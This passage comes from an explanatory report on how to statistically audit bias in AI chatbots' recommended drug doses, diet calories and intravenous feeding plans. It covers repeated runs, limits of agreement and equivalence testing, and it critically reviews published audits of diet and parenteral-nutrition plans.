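If a case costs $20 to prepare and a run costs $0.05, the rule gives 30 runs per case in the calorie example. About $800 would buy 40 cases with one run each, for a standard error of 57 kcal, 39 cases with 10 runs each, for 35 kcal, or 37 cases with 30 runs each, for 34 kcal. A few runs per case are therefore well worth their small cost, but going beyond about ten barely reduces the error.

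A small pilot is enough to decide whether to run each problem more times. With one run of each problem, the auditor can calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the differences by √n, but can't tell how much more runs would reduce it. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each problem.

### Repeated answers are not new cases

The most common mistake is to count every answer as a separate case. In the four-case audit, treating the 12 answers as independent gives a standard error of 83 kcal and a 95% interval from −484 to −116 kcal, which seems to show that the model's recommendations are too low. Counting the four cases instead gives the correct standard error of 129 kcal. With only four cases, the multiplier for the 95% interval is 3.18, and the interval runs from −711 to +111 kcal, which includes zero, so the model might have no bias.

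The answers aren't independent because all the runs of a case share its deviation. If the model goes unusually low on the first run of case A because of the case itself, the second and third runs of that case will be low too. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that repeated answers to a prompt may well be independent draws from what the model would say to that prompt, but that counting them like separate human participants makes confidence intervals too narrow.

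The mistake makes intervals too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (R − 1)ρ), where R is the number of runs per case and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between cases. In the calorie example ρ is 40,000/130,000, or 0.31, so with 10 runs per case the factor is 1.9. The 100 answers contain about as much information on the bias as single answers to 27 different cases. In the programming data ρ was typically 0.74, and with only five runs per case the intervals were about half as wide as they should have been.

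The simplest remedy is to average the runs within each case and analyse the averages as n data points. Each average already reflects case and run variation in the right proportions, so the ordinary standard error of the n averages agrees with the formula. Averaging also keeps a case with extra runs from counting more than the others.

Another method is to resample whole cases, a form of the *bootstrap*. The computer draws n cases at random from the audit, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of each case it draws. It computes the bias, repeats this several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This method doesn't assume a bell curve, but with ten cases or fewer the range tends to be too narrow.

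A *mixed model* fits the equation for d directly, treating the case deviations as random draws from a wider population. It estimates the bias and both variances at once, and works even when some answers are missing. When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, no variance estimate changed by more than 0.001. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version for right-or-wrong scores. *New Report*, a summary of that work by NIST, the US standards agency, illustrates the benefit with two reasoning tasks on which models averaged about 83%. On one task, models answered individual questions more consistently than on the other, but their performance varied more from question to question, a difference the averages alone would have hidden.

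All three remedies assume that the auditor wants conclusions about new cases. A hospital with ten standard feeding protocols may care only about those ten. Case-specific deviations are then part of the bias being estimated rather than a source of uncertainty, so the first term of the formula disappears. For 10 cases with 10 runs each, the standard error falls from 70 to 30 kcal. An auditor should say whether the interval applies only to the tested cases or also to new ones, because a model can be clearly biased on the ten protocols without good evidence that it is biased elsewhere.

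### Adding the wordings

Wordings add another term to the standard error: the variance between wordings divided by the number of wordings. No number of cases reduces it. If the average answer shifts by a standard deviation of 80 kcal from one wording to another, the audit of 40 cases with one run each has a standard error of 98 kcal, not 57, when all 40 use the same wording. Spreading the same 40 answers evenly over four wordings brings it down to 70 at no extra cost. (This assumes that a change of wording moves all cases by about the same amount. If it doesn't, the auditor needs each case in more than one wording to see the difference.)

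It's hard to predict whether wording will matter. Messing found that accuracy on MMLU varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, but also cites research in which formatting alone changed accuracy by 76 percentage points. In Kishore's simulation, scores from one wording and one run had a reliability of 0.74, where 1 would mean they ranked the texts perfectly. Four more runs raised it to 0.78, and three more wordings to 0.84. These values depend on variances Kishore chose, so they illustrate the calculation rather than predict an auditor's results.

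Messing reports that ignoring these sources of variation made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications. That range shouldn't be applied to dose or calorie audits, because in one application, a test of whether chatbot answers were safe, most of the neglected error came from the choice of AI judge, and no AI judge is needed to compare a number with a reference value.

### Noise in the questions and noise in the answers

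*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), a much larger study, divides variation in the same way as the case-and-run model, but uses test scores instead of signed differences. Wang calls the variation between questions *data noise* and the variation between answers to one question *prediction noise*. Their variances add up to the total variance.

Wang found that prediction noise (the random variation in each model's answers) is typically larger than data noise (the variation between questions). This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, but the results differ because Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions. Two similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the data noise. The prediction noise from the two models adds up instead of cancelling. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error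 from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers.

An auditor should therefore plan differently for comparing two models than for measuring the bias of one. Suppose two models both have the standard deviations in the calorie example, and their case-specific deviations correlate at 0.8. With 40 shared cases and one run of each, the difference between their biases has a standard error of 70 kcal. Ten runs of each case reduce this to 29 kcal. For a single model's bias, ten runs reduce the standard error only from 57 to 35 kcal.

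Wang also shows that averaging the variances within questions, as in the last column of the four-case table, estimates run-to-run variation much more precisely than comparing the overall averages of repeated runs, which wastes most of the information. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the within-question estimate had a variance about 500 times smaller. All of Wang's data are scores for correctness, so the sizes of the two noises may be quite different for doses or calories, although the algebra is the same.

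### What temperature zero hides

Messing points out that at temperature zero, the estimated variance between runs may be close to zero even if the model is almost evenly split between several answers. The hidden variation then appears as differences between cases, because the model settles on one answer for each case and repeating the case doesn't average it out. Wang measured both kinds of noise on a programming test at two temperatures. At 0.8, most of the noise came from variation among answers to the same question, and at 0.2, most came from differences between questions, but the total was about the same.

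Bias remains at temperature zero, but its size can differ from that at higher temperatures, as it did for the model whose answers were split between 1,800 and 2,400 kcal. An audit at temperature zero therefore measures the bias at that setting only. It suits a nutrition app that runs at temperature zero, but not a chatbot whose users get a higher temperature. For the app, one run per case is enough, with a few repeats as a check.

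### Tenfold errors, means and medians

If the correct dose is 5 mg, and a model recommends 5 mg in 99 runs out of 100 but misplaces the decimal point in the other and recommends 50 mg, its average recommendation is 5.45 mg. That is a bias of +0.45 mg, or 9%, although the model is exactly right 99% of the time. The median difference from the correct dose, which is the middle one when all the differences are put in order, is zero.

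The median and the mean are both correct, but a doctor could not see the pattern of errors from either one alone. The median describes the usual answer and does not reflect an error that might kill someone. The mean includes the error but makes it look like a slight tendency to overdose everybody. An auditor should report both, and list separately every answer that is wrong by a factor of, say, five or more. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) likewise asks researchers to report the mean and the median with measures of spread, and to justify the number of repetitions.

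Rare errors also make the standard error unreliable. With a 1% error rate, about two in three audits of 40 answers will contain no tenfold error and will report a bias of zero with no uncertainty. An audit that includes one will report a bias of +1.1 mg. An audit needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance of including at least one. More runs help here, provided that the error can occur in any case. If it occurs only when the prescription is in micrograms, the audit needs more prescriptions in micrograms.

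For quantities that can be wrong by a multiple, the auditor can also analyse the base-10 logarithm of the AI's number divided by the reference. Ten times too much then counts as +1 and ten times too little as −1, so the two errors cancel if they are equally common. They don't cancel in milligrams. If the reference dose is 5 mg, 50 mg is 45 mg too high, but 0.5 mg is only 4.5 mg too low. The logarithm is better for detecting a consistent proportional error but worse for judging harm, since a tenfold overdose and a tenfold underdose are rarely equally dangerous.

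Someone should read the extreme answers before attributing them to the model, because the software that extracts a number from a paragraph may have picked up the weekly total or a figure in different units.

### A protocol for repeated queries

Extraction errors of this sort affected the most detailed protocol so far for repeated questioning, *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), which sets out how to audit the brands that chatbots recommend. The first version prescribed fixed numbers of runs, such as five to seven for an exploratory study and 15 to 20 for a rigorous one. The corrected version withdraws these numbers because they were based on synthetic data that the analysis code had substituted for the real data. One field meant to count brands had counted the word "Research". In the answers of two models, 100 of 117 supposed brand mentions were the strings "away" and "ember", mostly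 inside longer words.

The corrected protocol starts with a pilot of about ten runs. The auditor estimates the two variances and calculates:

runs needed = 4 × run variance / case variance

In a study of 250 different questions about brands, one or two runs were enough for 80% of the variance among the case averages to reflect real differences between cases. In another study, which used five versions of a single question about gifts, the estimate was 56 runs, and its confidence interval had no upper limit. A fixed number of runs would have been too many for the first study or too few for the second.

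The rule held up well when Żatuchin tested it on three collections of repeated answers from other research groups, two about political opinions and one about standard AI tests. Of 39 predictions of how reliable the averages would be, 37 were accurate and two were partly accurate. The fixed numbers of runs failed in all three collections. Żatuchin runs a company that sells a product based on the protocol, but the correction is unusually frank, and the outside data independently support the rule.

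This rule is poorly suited to an audit of bias, though, because it gives the number of runs needed to tell cases apart, for example to find out which patients a model treats unusually. In the calorie example, the rule gives nine runs per case. Nine runs on each of 40 cases would give a standard error of 35 kcal for the bias, whereas one run on each of 360 cases would give 19 kcal. If a model's average answer were exactly 300 kcal too low for every patient, the case variance would be zero and the rule would require infinitely many runs, even though such a uniform bias is the easiest kind to measure.

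The protocol can show that a model's answers are reproducible, but it also has no reference standard, because there is no correct number of brands to recommend. Someone auditing AI-recommended doses can use the pilot, the fixed record of model versions and the mixed model, but must add reference values. They should also replace the recommended temperature of 0.3 with the setting patients or doctors use.

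Żatuchin's simulations are more directly useful for the narrower task of checking whether one detail changes the answer for one case. For example, an auditor might send the same patient's record with "male" and then with "female" and compare the doses. With five runs of each version, the simulated test detected even a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs of each version. Adding more patients can't make up for too few runs here, because the question is about a single patient.

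## How close to the standard is close enough?

An average error of 25 kcal a day in a model's calorie recommendations is probably harmless, but a model with that average might recommend 450 kcal too little for one person and 500 kcal too much for another. An auditor therefore needs to judge the average error and the individual errors separately, against limits set before seeing the results.

### Limits of agreement

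To check how closely two sets of measurements agree, medical researchers usually use a method that the statisticians Bland and Altman devised for comparing instruments. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (1986), they demonstrated it on a standard and a "mini" version of a meter that measures how fast a person can breathe out. Bland tested 17 colleagues and relatives with both meters.

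In this method, the researcher calculates the difference between the two readings for each person and plots it against the average of the two. The mean of these differences estimates the bias. The *limits of agreement* are the mean plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between these limits.

The mini meter read 2.1 litres per minute higher on average, which is negligible. But the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8, so the limits of agreement ran from about −76 to +80 (with 1.96 rounded up to 2). Bland and Altman judged this unacceptable for treating patients. They would have accepted differences of up to 10.

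The two meters' readings had a correlation of 0.94, but a high correlation does not mean the readings agree. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and points on any upward-sloping line have a correlation of 1. A model that always recommends half the correct dose has a correlation of 1 with the standard, and so does a model that sets every calorie target 300 kcal too low.

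Correlation also depends on how varied the cases are. For the meters, it was 0.88 among people with readings below 500 and 0.90 among those above, both lower than the 0.94 for everyone together. But the meters can't have agreed worse in both groups than they did overall. An auditor could raise a model's correlation with the standard by adding very small and very large people to the cases.

### Limits when cases are repeated

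The basic calculation assumes one difference per case. For repeated measurements, Bland and Altman (2007) warn in *Agreement between methods of measurement with multiple observations per individual* that treating every run as a separate case, or averaging each case's runs first, can make the limits of agreement too narrow. Averaging removes variation that a user who asks only once will experience.

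For a single answer to a new case, the correct variance is the case variance plus the run variance. In the four-case audit described earlier, the case variance was 53,333, the run variance was 40,000, and the bias was −300 kcal.

| Calculation | Standard deviation | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 answers treated as separate cases | 289 kcal | −867 to +267 kcal |
| Runs averaged within each case | 258 kcal | −806 to +206 kcal |
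| Case variance plus run variance | 306 kcal | −899 to +299 kcal |

Averaging first is right only if users also receive an average, for example from an app that queries the model three times and displays the mean. Bland and Altman's data had 60 pairs of heart measurements from 12 patients, and the shortcuts barely changed the limits because the differences varied much more between patients than within them. Averaging distorts the limits more when most of the variation is between runs.

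### Is the bias small enough?

The auditor sets the *equivalence margin*, the largest bias that would be harmless, before seeing any answers. Otherwise it is too easy to pick a margin that the model passes. The auditor should base the margin on the consequences of an error. For instance, Diabettech's threshold of two units of insulin corresponds to 20 g of carbohydrate.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) suggests that psychologists with no practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample is large enough to detect. This is a poor rule for safety audits, because it gives small audits lenient margins. If the differences have a standard deviation of 242 kcal, an audit of 40 cases would get a margin of about 112 kcal, and an audit of 10 cases about 224 kcal.

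An equivalence test starts by assuming that the bias is too large and looks for evidence against that. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one for whether the bias is above the lower end of the margin and one for whether it is below the upper end. The model passes only if both results are significant.

Suppose a chatbot sets a calorie target once for each of 40 people whose requirements researchers have measured precisely. Its targets average 25 kcal too high, and the errors have a standard deviation of 242 kcal, so the standard error of the bias is 38 kcal. With a margin of ±100 kcal, the estimated bias is 125 kcal (3.3 standard errors) above the lower end and 75 kcal (2.0 standard errors) below the upper end. Both distances exceed the 1.68 standard errors required with 40 cases, so the chatbot passes.

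A confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. The 90% interval for the bias runs from −40 to +90 kcal, entirely inside the margin. The right interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at one end of the interval.

But the limits of agreement run from −450 to +500 kcal. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 68% of the answers are off by more than 100 kcal, and about 22% by more than 300. The model is accurate enough on average for a caterer to use its figures to order food for a large group, but its individual errors are too large for any of the 40 people to rely on their own target.

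The limits are estimates too. Bland and Altman give the standard error of each limit as roughly the standard deviation times √(3/n), which is 66 kcal here. The 95% interval is −584 to −316 kcal for the lower limit and +366 to +634 kcal for the upper limit. Even the narrowest limits within these intervals allow errors of more than 300 kcal in both directions.

Wide limits of agreement are evidence against the AI only if the standard is precise for individuals. The National Academies' equation has a standard error of 241 kcal for women, so even an AI that gave every woman's true requirement would have limits of about ±470 kcal when compared with the equation.

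### A non-significant difference is not agreement

Many researchers report that there is no difference when their test doesn't find a statistically significant one. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate. The University of Oxford, announcing a 2026 paper on the problem, reports that about half of research papers and conference presentations still make this mistake.

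An auditor who makes this mistake is more likely to miss a real bias in a small audit, because the bias is less likely to be statistically significant with fewer cases. Lakens distinguishes four possible results, depending on whether the difference is significant and whether it has been shown to fall within the margin. The four invented audits below illustrate these results with a margin of ±100 kcal.

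| Estimated bias | 95% interval | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Shown to be within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +25 kcal | −53 to +103 | −40 to +90 | No | Yes |
| +20 kcal | +8 to +32 | +10 to +30 | Yes | Yes |
| −180 kcal | −239 to −121 | −229 to −131 | Yes | No |
| −300 kcal | −711 to +111 | −604 to +4 | No | No |

The bottom row shows the four-case audit, which is inconclusive. An auditor who looked only for a significant difference would clear the model in that audit and fault the one with a bias of +20 kcal, which is real but harmless.

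Bland and Altman give an example of a harmless bias. A fingertip-style oxygen sensor read on average 0.42 percentage points lower than an established monitor, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.70 points lower. The difference was statistically significant, but the limits of agreement, −2.8 to +2.0 points, were narrow enough for doctors to use either device.

An equivalence test alone can't distinguish an inconclusive audit from one that has found a harmful bias. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) recommend three-sided testing, which checks whether the difference is significantly below, within or above the margin. For the model in the table with a bias of −180 kcal, this would show that its recommendations are too low by more than the margin.

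### Why doses need ratios

Suppose the correct dose for two patients is 10 mg each, and an AI recommends 5 mg for one and 20 mg for the other. It is wrong by a factor of two both times, once too low and once too high. But the percentage differences are −50% and +100%, which average +25% and make the AI seem to recommend doses that are too high.

Percentages cause this problem because a dose can fall by at most 100% but can rise without limit. Cole and Altman (2017), in *Percentage differences, symmetry, and natural logarithms*, show the same asymmetry in height data, where men are 8.4% taller than women but women are 7.7% shorter than men. They recommend multiplying the difference between the natural logarithms of the two values by 100, which gives 8.04% in both directions.

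For doses, the auditor can take the logarithm of the AI's dose divided by the reference dose, so that opposite errors cancel. With natural logarithms, half the reference dose gives −0.69 and double gives +0.69. The auditor then calculates the bias and the limits of agreement from these logarithms and converts them back to ratios. A bias of −0.105, for example, becomes a ratio of 0.90, meaning that the AI's doses are typically 10% too low. When Bland and Altman did this for two ultrasound measurements of how fast the heart muscle shortens, the limits were 0.80 and 1.27, so one measurement could be 20% below the other or 27% above it.

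The average of +25% is still the right figure for some purposes. For example, a pharmacy that filled both prescriptions would use 25 mg instead of 20, which is 25% more. Ratios also can't include a recommendation of zero, so the auditor has to report "give none" answers separately.

The US drug regulator, the FDA, judges whether two versions of a medicine are equivalent by the ratio of their average drug exposures. Under its October 2024 guidance, the 90% confidence interval for this ratio should lie between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical on the log scale, because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8.

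These limits would be dangerous for AI doses if nothing else were checked. Suppose an AI halves the correct dose for 20 patients and doubles it for another 20. Its geometric mean ratio is exactly 100%, with a 90% interval from 83% to 121%, so it passes even though every dose is wrong. Drug regulators have also looked beyond averages. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA's 1992 guidance covered average equivalence, and its 2001 guidance introduced population and individual equivalence, which also account for variation.

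### Bias that grows with the quantity

A single figure for bias can mislead if the error depends on the size of the quantity. Suppose a model's bias is 400 kcal minus 20% of the person's requirement. Its targets are 80 kcal too high for someone who needs 1,600 kcal, right for someone who needs 2,000, and 200 kcal too low for someone who needs 3,000. An audit of office workers who need 2,000 kcal on average would find no bias, while an audit of athletes would find the targets too low.

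To find such a pattern, the auditor fits a line to the differences, but the result depends on what the auditor plots them against. Bland and Altman's plot uses the average of the AI's value and the reference value. If the reference has almost no random error, using this average creates a false trend. An AI value that is too high by chance raises both the difference and the average, so positive differences collect on the right of the plot and negative ones on the left.

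Suppose people's requirements have a standard deviation of 300 kcal, and an unbiased model's answers vary randomly around them with the same standard deviation. Plotting the differences between the answers and the reference requirements against the average of the two would show a false trend, with the differences rising by 40 kcal for every 100 kcal increase in the average. Averaging ten runs of each case before plotting would shrink this trend to about 5 kcal per 100 kcal, and plotting the differences against the reference instead would remove it.

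*The Bland-Altman method should not be used when one of the two...* (Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues, 2022) shows that a false upward trend can also hide a real downward one. The study compared a phone app that estimates calories from meal photos with a dietitian who weighed the food. The app seemed almost unbiased when the differences were plotted against the average of the two measurements, but plotting them against the dietitian's values showed that it overestimated items under about 200 kcal and underestimated larger ones.

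If the reference varies randomly, plotting the difference against it creates the opposite illusion. When a dietitian happens to guess high, the case moves to the right and the AI's difference becomes more negative. *Comparing methods of measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1995) illustrates this with 200 pairs of blood pressure readings taken at the finger and the arm. The difference, finger minus arm, had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading (the standard method), +0.44 with the finger reading, and +0.17 with the average of the two.

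Statisticians still disagree about whether to plot differences against the reference. In a 2021 reply to critics, Mansournia, Waters, Nazemipour, Bland and Altman dismiss one argument for doing so as a generalisation from a narrow and somewhat unrealistic situation. Errorless references may be rare among medical instruments, but they are common in AI audits, where a formula or a written rule gives the same value every time. When an audit has such a reference, it belongs on the horizontal axis.

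When the reference is one expert's estimates, it is usually safer to plot the differences against the average of the expert's and the AI's numbers than against the expert's alone, provided that the expert and the AI vary by similar amounts. Taffé and colleagues would plot against the reference only if the true values have at least 100 times the variance of the reference's errors. For example, if true requirements have a standard deviation of 300 kcal, the reference's errors can have a standard deviation of at most 30 kcal. In less clear cases, *Bland and Altman agreement method* (Cesana and Antonelli, 2023) recommends calculating how large a false slope each plot would produce.

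An auditor who finds a real trend in the bias should report it at several values, such as 1,600, 2,000 and 3,000 kcal, instead of as one average. The limits of agreement may need the same treatment, because the scatter often grows with the quantity. If the bias and the scatter both grow roughly in proportion to the quantity, the auditor can use ratios instead of differences, and one set of figures will cover the whole range.

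### Unequal harm and hard limits

Two hypothetical insulin calculators have a bias of zero. Calculator A gives one unit too little nine times out of ten and nine units too much the tenth time. Calculator B makes the same errors in the opposite direction. They have the same variance and mean squared error, but A is far more likely to cause a dangerous drop in blood sugar.

Giving overdoses more weight doesn't necessarily reveal this. If each unit too much counts three times as heavily as each unit too little, both calculators average 3.6 points of harm per dose, because with zero bias the total excess equals the total shortfall. Counting large errors does reveal the problem, since 10% of A's doses are more than five units too high and none of B's are. An auditor should therefore report, separately for each direction, how often the answers miss by enough to cause harm.

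Lakens points out that the equivalence margin can also be asymmetric. For insulin, it might run from −2 to +1 units. A model with a 90% interval from −1.4 to −0.2 would pass, but one with an interval from +0.2 to +1.4 would not.

Where a rule sets a hard limit, such as a maximum daily dose, the auditor should count the answers past the limit that applies to each patient and report the worst one. The limits of agreement are a poor guide to how common these violations are, because their calculation is based on a bell curve and dangerous answers are often isolated errors. The auditor should also report how many cases the violations came from. Six violations in 400 answers could all involve one patient with kidney disease, which suggests a specific gap in the model's knowledge, or six unrelated patients, which suggests anyone could be affected.

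Finding no violations doesn't prove that there are none. If 40 independent cases produce no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence.

Extreme answers should stay in the analysis. The FDA doesn't allow companies to drop extreme values from equivalence studies merely because a statistical test flags them, and it requires companies to set exclusion rules in advance. An auditor can reasonably exclude an answer that the software misread, but not a tenfold overdose that the model actually recommended.

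### Ranges, refusals and missing numbers

Chatbots often reply with something other than a single number. The auditor should decide how to score such replies before collecting them.

| Reply | Score used for the bias | What else to report |
|---|---|---|
| A range, such as 1,800 to 2,200 kcal | The midpoint | The width, and whether the range contains the reference value |
| A ceiling, such as "no more than 4 g" | None | Whether the ceiling is above the permitted limit |
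| Different numbers for different conditions | The number that fits the case | How often none of them fits |
| A request for more information | None, or the answer after a scripted reply | How often, and whether the information was necessary |
| A refusal | None | The share of refusals for each type of case |
| A reply the software can't read | The number a person finds in it | How many needed reading by hand |
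| A server error | The result of a new run | The number of new runs |

Midpoints alone make vague answers look accurate. If the standard is 2,100 kcal, a range of 1,500 to 2,700 has a signed difference of zero, but a user could follow it and still eat 600 kcal too little. The auditor can also calculate the bias from the lower end of every range, and again from the upper end, to show what would happen to users who always chose that end. For a hard limit, only the upper end matters. When differences are measured as ratios, the midpoint is the square root of the product of the two ends, so 5 to 20 mg counts as 10 mg.

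The standard may also be a range. If dietitians accept anything from 1,900 to 2,300 kcal, an answer inside the range scores zero and an answer of 1,800 scores −100. A model that always answers 1,900 would score zero even though its answers are always at the bottom of the range, so the auditor should also report the average difference from the dietitians' best figure.

A refusal should never count as a recommendation of zero, and it isn't always a fault. A model is right to decline to give a child's dose if it doesn't know the child's weight. But leaving refusals out can distort the estimate of bias. *FDA finalizes two guidances for industry on establishing bioequivalence* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA warns in its new statistical guidance that missing data can cause bias and misleading conclusions in drug studies, where patients drop out for reasons such as side effects.

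The auditor can calculate how much the missing answers could change the average. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 cases with an average difference of −50 kcal and refuses the other 20. If the average difference on those 20 could be anywhere from −600 to +600 kcal, the average over all 100 could be anywhere from −160 to +80 kcal. With a margin of ±100 kcal, the model might pass on the 80 cases it answered, but the auditor can't say that it passes on all 100.

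Refusals also complicate comparisons between models. If one model answers all 100 cases and another refuses the hardest 20, the second may appear more accurate only because it answered easier cases. The auditor should compare their biases on the 80 cases both answered and report the refusals as well. The auditor should also check the first model's answers to the other 20 cases separately, because a refusal there may be safer than a bad number.

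## What have audits of doses, diets and intravenous feeding found?

Chatbots' diet plans usually contain too little energy, while their plans for feeding intensive-care patients through a vein contain too much. Audits of drug doses have also found large errors, but most counted wrong answers without recording whether the doses were too high or too low. The evidence on diets is the strongest because several audits found shortfalls using different reference standards. The evidence on intravenous feeding comes from a single audit, in which one pharmacist set every reference value.

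### Diet plans for overweight teenagers

In March 2026, Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal reported in *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* that chatbots' plans averaged almost 700 kcal a day less than a dietitian's. They invented four 15-year-olds, an overweight boy and girl and an obese boy and girl. They gave each teenager's age, sex, height and weight, in Turkish, to the free versions of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Bing Chat and Perplexity) and asked for a three-day weight-loss plan. They then used nutrition software to add up the energy in each day's food and compared it with a dietitian's menu for the same teenager.

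Five chatbots each planned three days of meals for four teenagers, giving 60 daily plans. On average, these contained 695 kcal less than the dietitian's menus, with limits of agreement from −1,473 to +82 kcal. They also averaged 115 g less carbohydrate, 20 g less protein and 16 g less fat. Carbohydrate provides about 4 kcal per gram, so the missing carbohydrate accounts for about two-thirds of the missing energy.

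Part of the shortfall arose because the researchers asked the chatbots for weight-loss plans, while the dietitian cut energy only for the two obese teenagers, by 500 kcal a day. For the two overweight teenagers, the dietitian aimed to hold their weight steady or slow its rise. If the dietitian had also cut 500 kcal from those two menus, the average difference across all four would have been about −445 kcal.

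The dietitian and the chatbots may also have assumed different levels of activity. The dietitian multiplied each teenager's resting energy use by 1.55, but the prompts didn't mention activity. If a chatbot used 1.4 instead, its target for a teenager who burns 1,600 kcal a day at rest would be 240 kcal lower.

A single dietitian wrote the reference menus, with one day for each teenager. If the menu for the obese boy happened to be 200 kcal too high, all 15 AI plans for him would look 200 kcal too low. The menus also departed from the guideline they were supposed to represent. Bilen and colleagues cite a recommended range of 25% to 35% of energy from fat, but the dietitian's menus had 36% to 37%. The chatbots' plans had 41.5% to 44.5%, so they exceeded the range by more. (They had a larger share of fat but fewer grams of it, because they contained less food overall.)

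The reported 95% interval for the energy shortfall, 595 to 796 kcal, is too narrow. Bilen and colleagues say their unit of analysis is one chatbot's plans for one teenager, averaged over the three days, which gives 20 data points. But their significance test treats all 60 days as independent. With 20 data points and the same spread, the interval would run from about 514 to 877 kcal. Even that may be too narrow, because all five chatbots' plans for a teenager share one reference menu, but no reasonable correction would widen the interval enough to include zero. The researchers ran each chatbot in two sessions, but the 60 plans come from only one, so the results don't show how much the plans vary from run to run.

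Their finding that the fat shortfall shrinks as the amount of fat rises may be an artefact. They compared the shortfall with the average of the AI's and the dietitian's values, which can create the false trend described earlier. The risk is high because the dietitian's menus supply only four values, while the AI plans vary from day to day.

The paper's discussion also gets the direction of the protein difference wrong. Bilen and colleagues subtracted the AI's value from the dietitian's, so their figure of +19.9 g means that the AI plans had less protein. In the discussion, they describe it as an increase and warn about the effects of high protein intake on the kidneys. Protein did supply a larger share of the energy in the AI plans (21.5% to 23.7%, compared with 18% to 20% in the dietitian's menus), but the total amount of protein was lower.

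Even after these corrections, the chatbots' plans clearly contained less energy than the dietitian's, but the size of the gap is uncertain. If both had aimed for weight loss, the gap would probably have been closer to 450 kcal than 700, and using a different dietitian could have made it considerably larger or smaller.

### Do other diet audits agree?

Audits using other reference standards have also found that AI plans provide too little energy. The plans for pregnant women described earlier were too low in all nine comparisons, by an average of 309 kcal. *Large Language Models as Clinical Nutrition Decision Tools* compared three-day plans for people with type 2 diabetes with a reference diet of 1,800 kcal. The AI plans averaged 208 kcal less, with limits of agreement from −649 to +234 kcal. This average shortfall exceeds the study's threshold for clinical relevance, which is 10%, or 180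 kcal.

In the diabetes plans, carbohydrate accounts for the whole energy shortfall. The plans had 77 g less carbohydrate than the reference diet, or about 308 kcal less, but 13 g more protein and 3 g more fat, which added about 75 kcal. The teenagers' plans were also short mainly of carbohydrate, though they had less protein and fat too. An audit that reported only total energy would have missed that the shortfall was mainly in carbohydrate, the nutrient that matters most for blood sugar.

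These comparisons all depend on someone's view of how much a person should eat. Dobrowolski avoided that problem by stating the daily energy target in the request, so the chatbots only had to write menus that added up to it. The study tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot with targets of 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 kcal. ChatGPT's 2,000 kcal menus fell about 14% short. Across all three chatbots, the menus almost always contained too little energy, some by more than 500 kcal. Depending on the target, 63% to 94% of the menus missed it by more than 10%. Gemini did significantly worse overall than the other two.

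A menu can therefore provide too few calories even when the chatbot has the right target. With a 14% shortfall, a chatbot that correctly set a teenager's target at 2,200 kcal would write a menu of about 1,900 kcal. Bilen and colleagues measured only the food in the menus, so their result combines any error in the chatbots' targets with any error in turning those targets into meals. An auditor can separate the two by recording both the daily target a chatbot states and the total its menu provides. Users who take only the target from a chatbot and plan their own meals avoid the chatbot's errors in turning targets into meals.

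### Intravenous feeding

Patients who can't absorb food through the gut may receive all their nutrients through a vein, which doctors call total parenteral nutrition. In *Clinical evaluation of AI Chatbots’ performance and safety for total parenteral nutrition*, Alomair (2026) gave ten simulated intensive-care cases to the free versions of four chatbots on 27 June 2026 and asked for plans that followed American and European guidelines. The cases included patients with kidney failure, liver problems, obesity and severe malnutrition risks. Copilot refused every case, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity each produced one plan per case, for a total of 30.

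Unlike the diet plans, these recommendations were mostly too high compared with a pharmacist's reference plans. Potassium amounts are in milliequivalents (mEq), a unit doctors use for dissolved salts.

| Daily quantity | Plans that gave a value | Average difference | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 30 | +510 kcal | −431 to +1,451 kcal |
| Protein | 30 | +24 g | −62 to +111 g |
| Potassium | 20 | +40 mEq | −9 to +90 mEq |

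All three chatbots tended to recommend more energy than the pharmacist, with a median difference of +50% for ChatGPT, +49% for Gemini and +30% for Perplexity. Only 20% of the energy figures and 5% of the potassium doses were within 20% of the pharmacist's. The potassium errors are more dangerous because too much potassium can stop the heart, especially in patients whose kidneys can't remove it. Six plans included high doses of potassium for patients who had impaired kidneys, produced little urine or were on dialysis.

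The energy excess is too large to be a chance result of which ten cases Alomair chose. The limits of agreement imply a standard deviation of about 480 kcal. If we treat the ten cases as the data points and assume that averaging the three chatbots doesn't reduce the spread, the 95% interval for the mean excess is about +167 to +853 kcal.

The reference plans are a bigger source of doubt. One pharmacist, Alomair, wrote the cases and the reference plans and graded the chatbots' answers. No second expert checked the reference plans, although Alomair acknowledges that a case may have several acceptable plans. The reference values seem to be toward the low end of the acceptable range, because the chatbots' median fat dose was more than double Alomair's, yet Alomair recorded a fat-dose error in only one of the 30 plans. If much higher doses are also acceptable, part of the energy excess may reflect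 one pharmacist's caution.

Timing could also affect the comparison. Alomair's reference plans listed both an initial energy intake and a later target, since doctors often start intravenous feeding slowly and build it up. If a chatbot gave only the final target, its figure would look too high beside the initial one, even if it matched the pharmacist's target.

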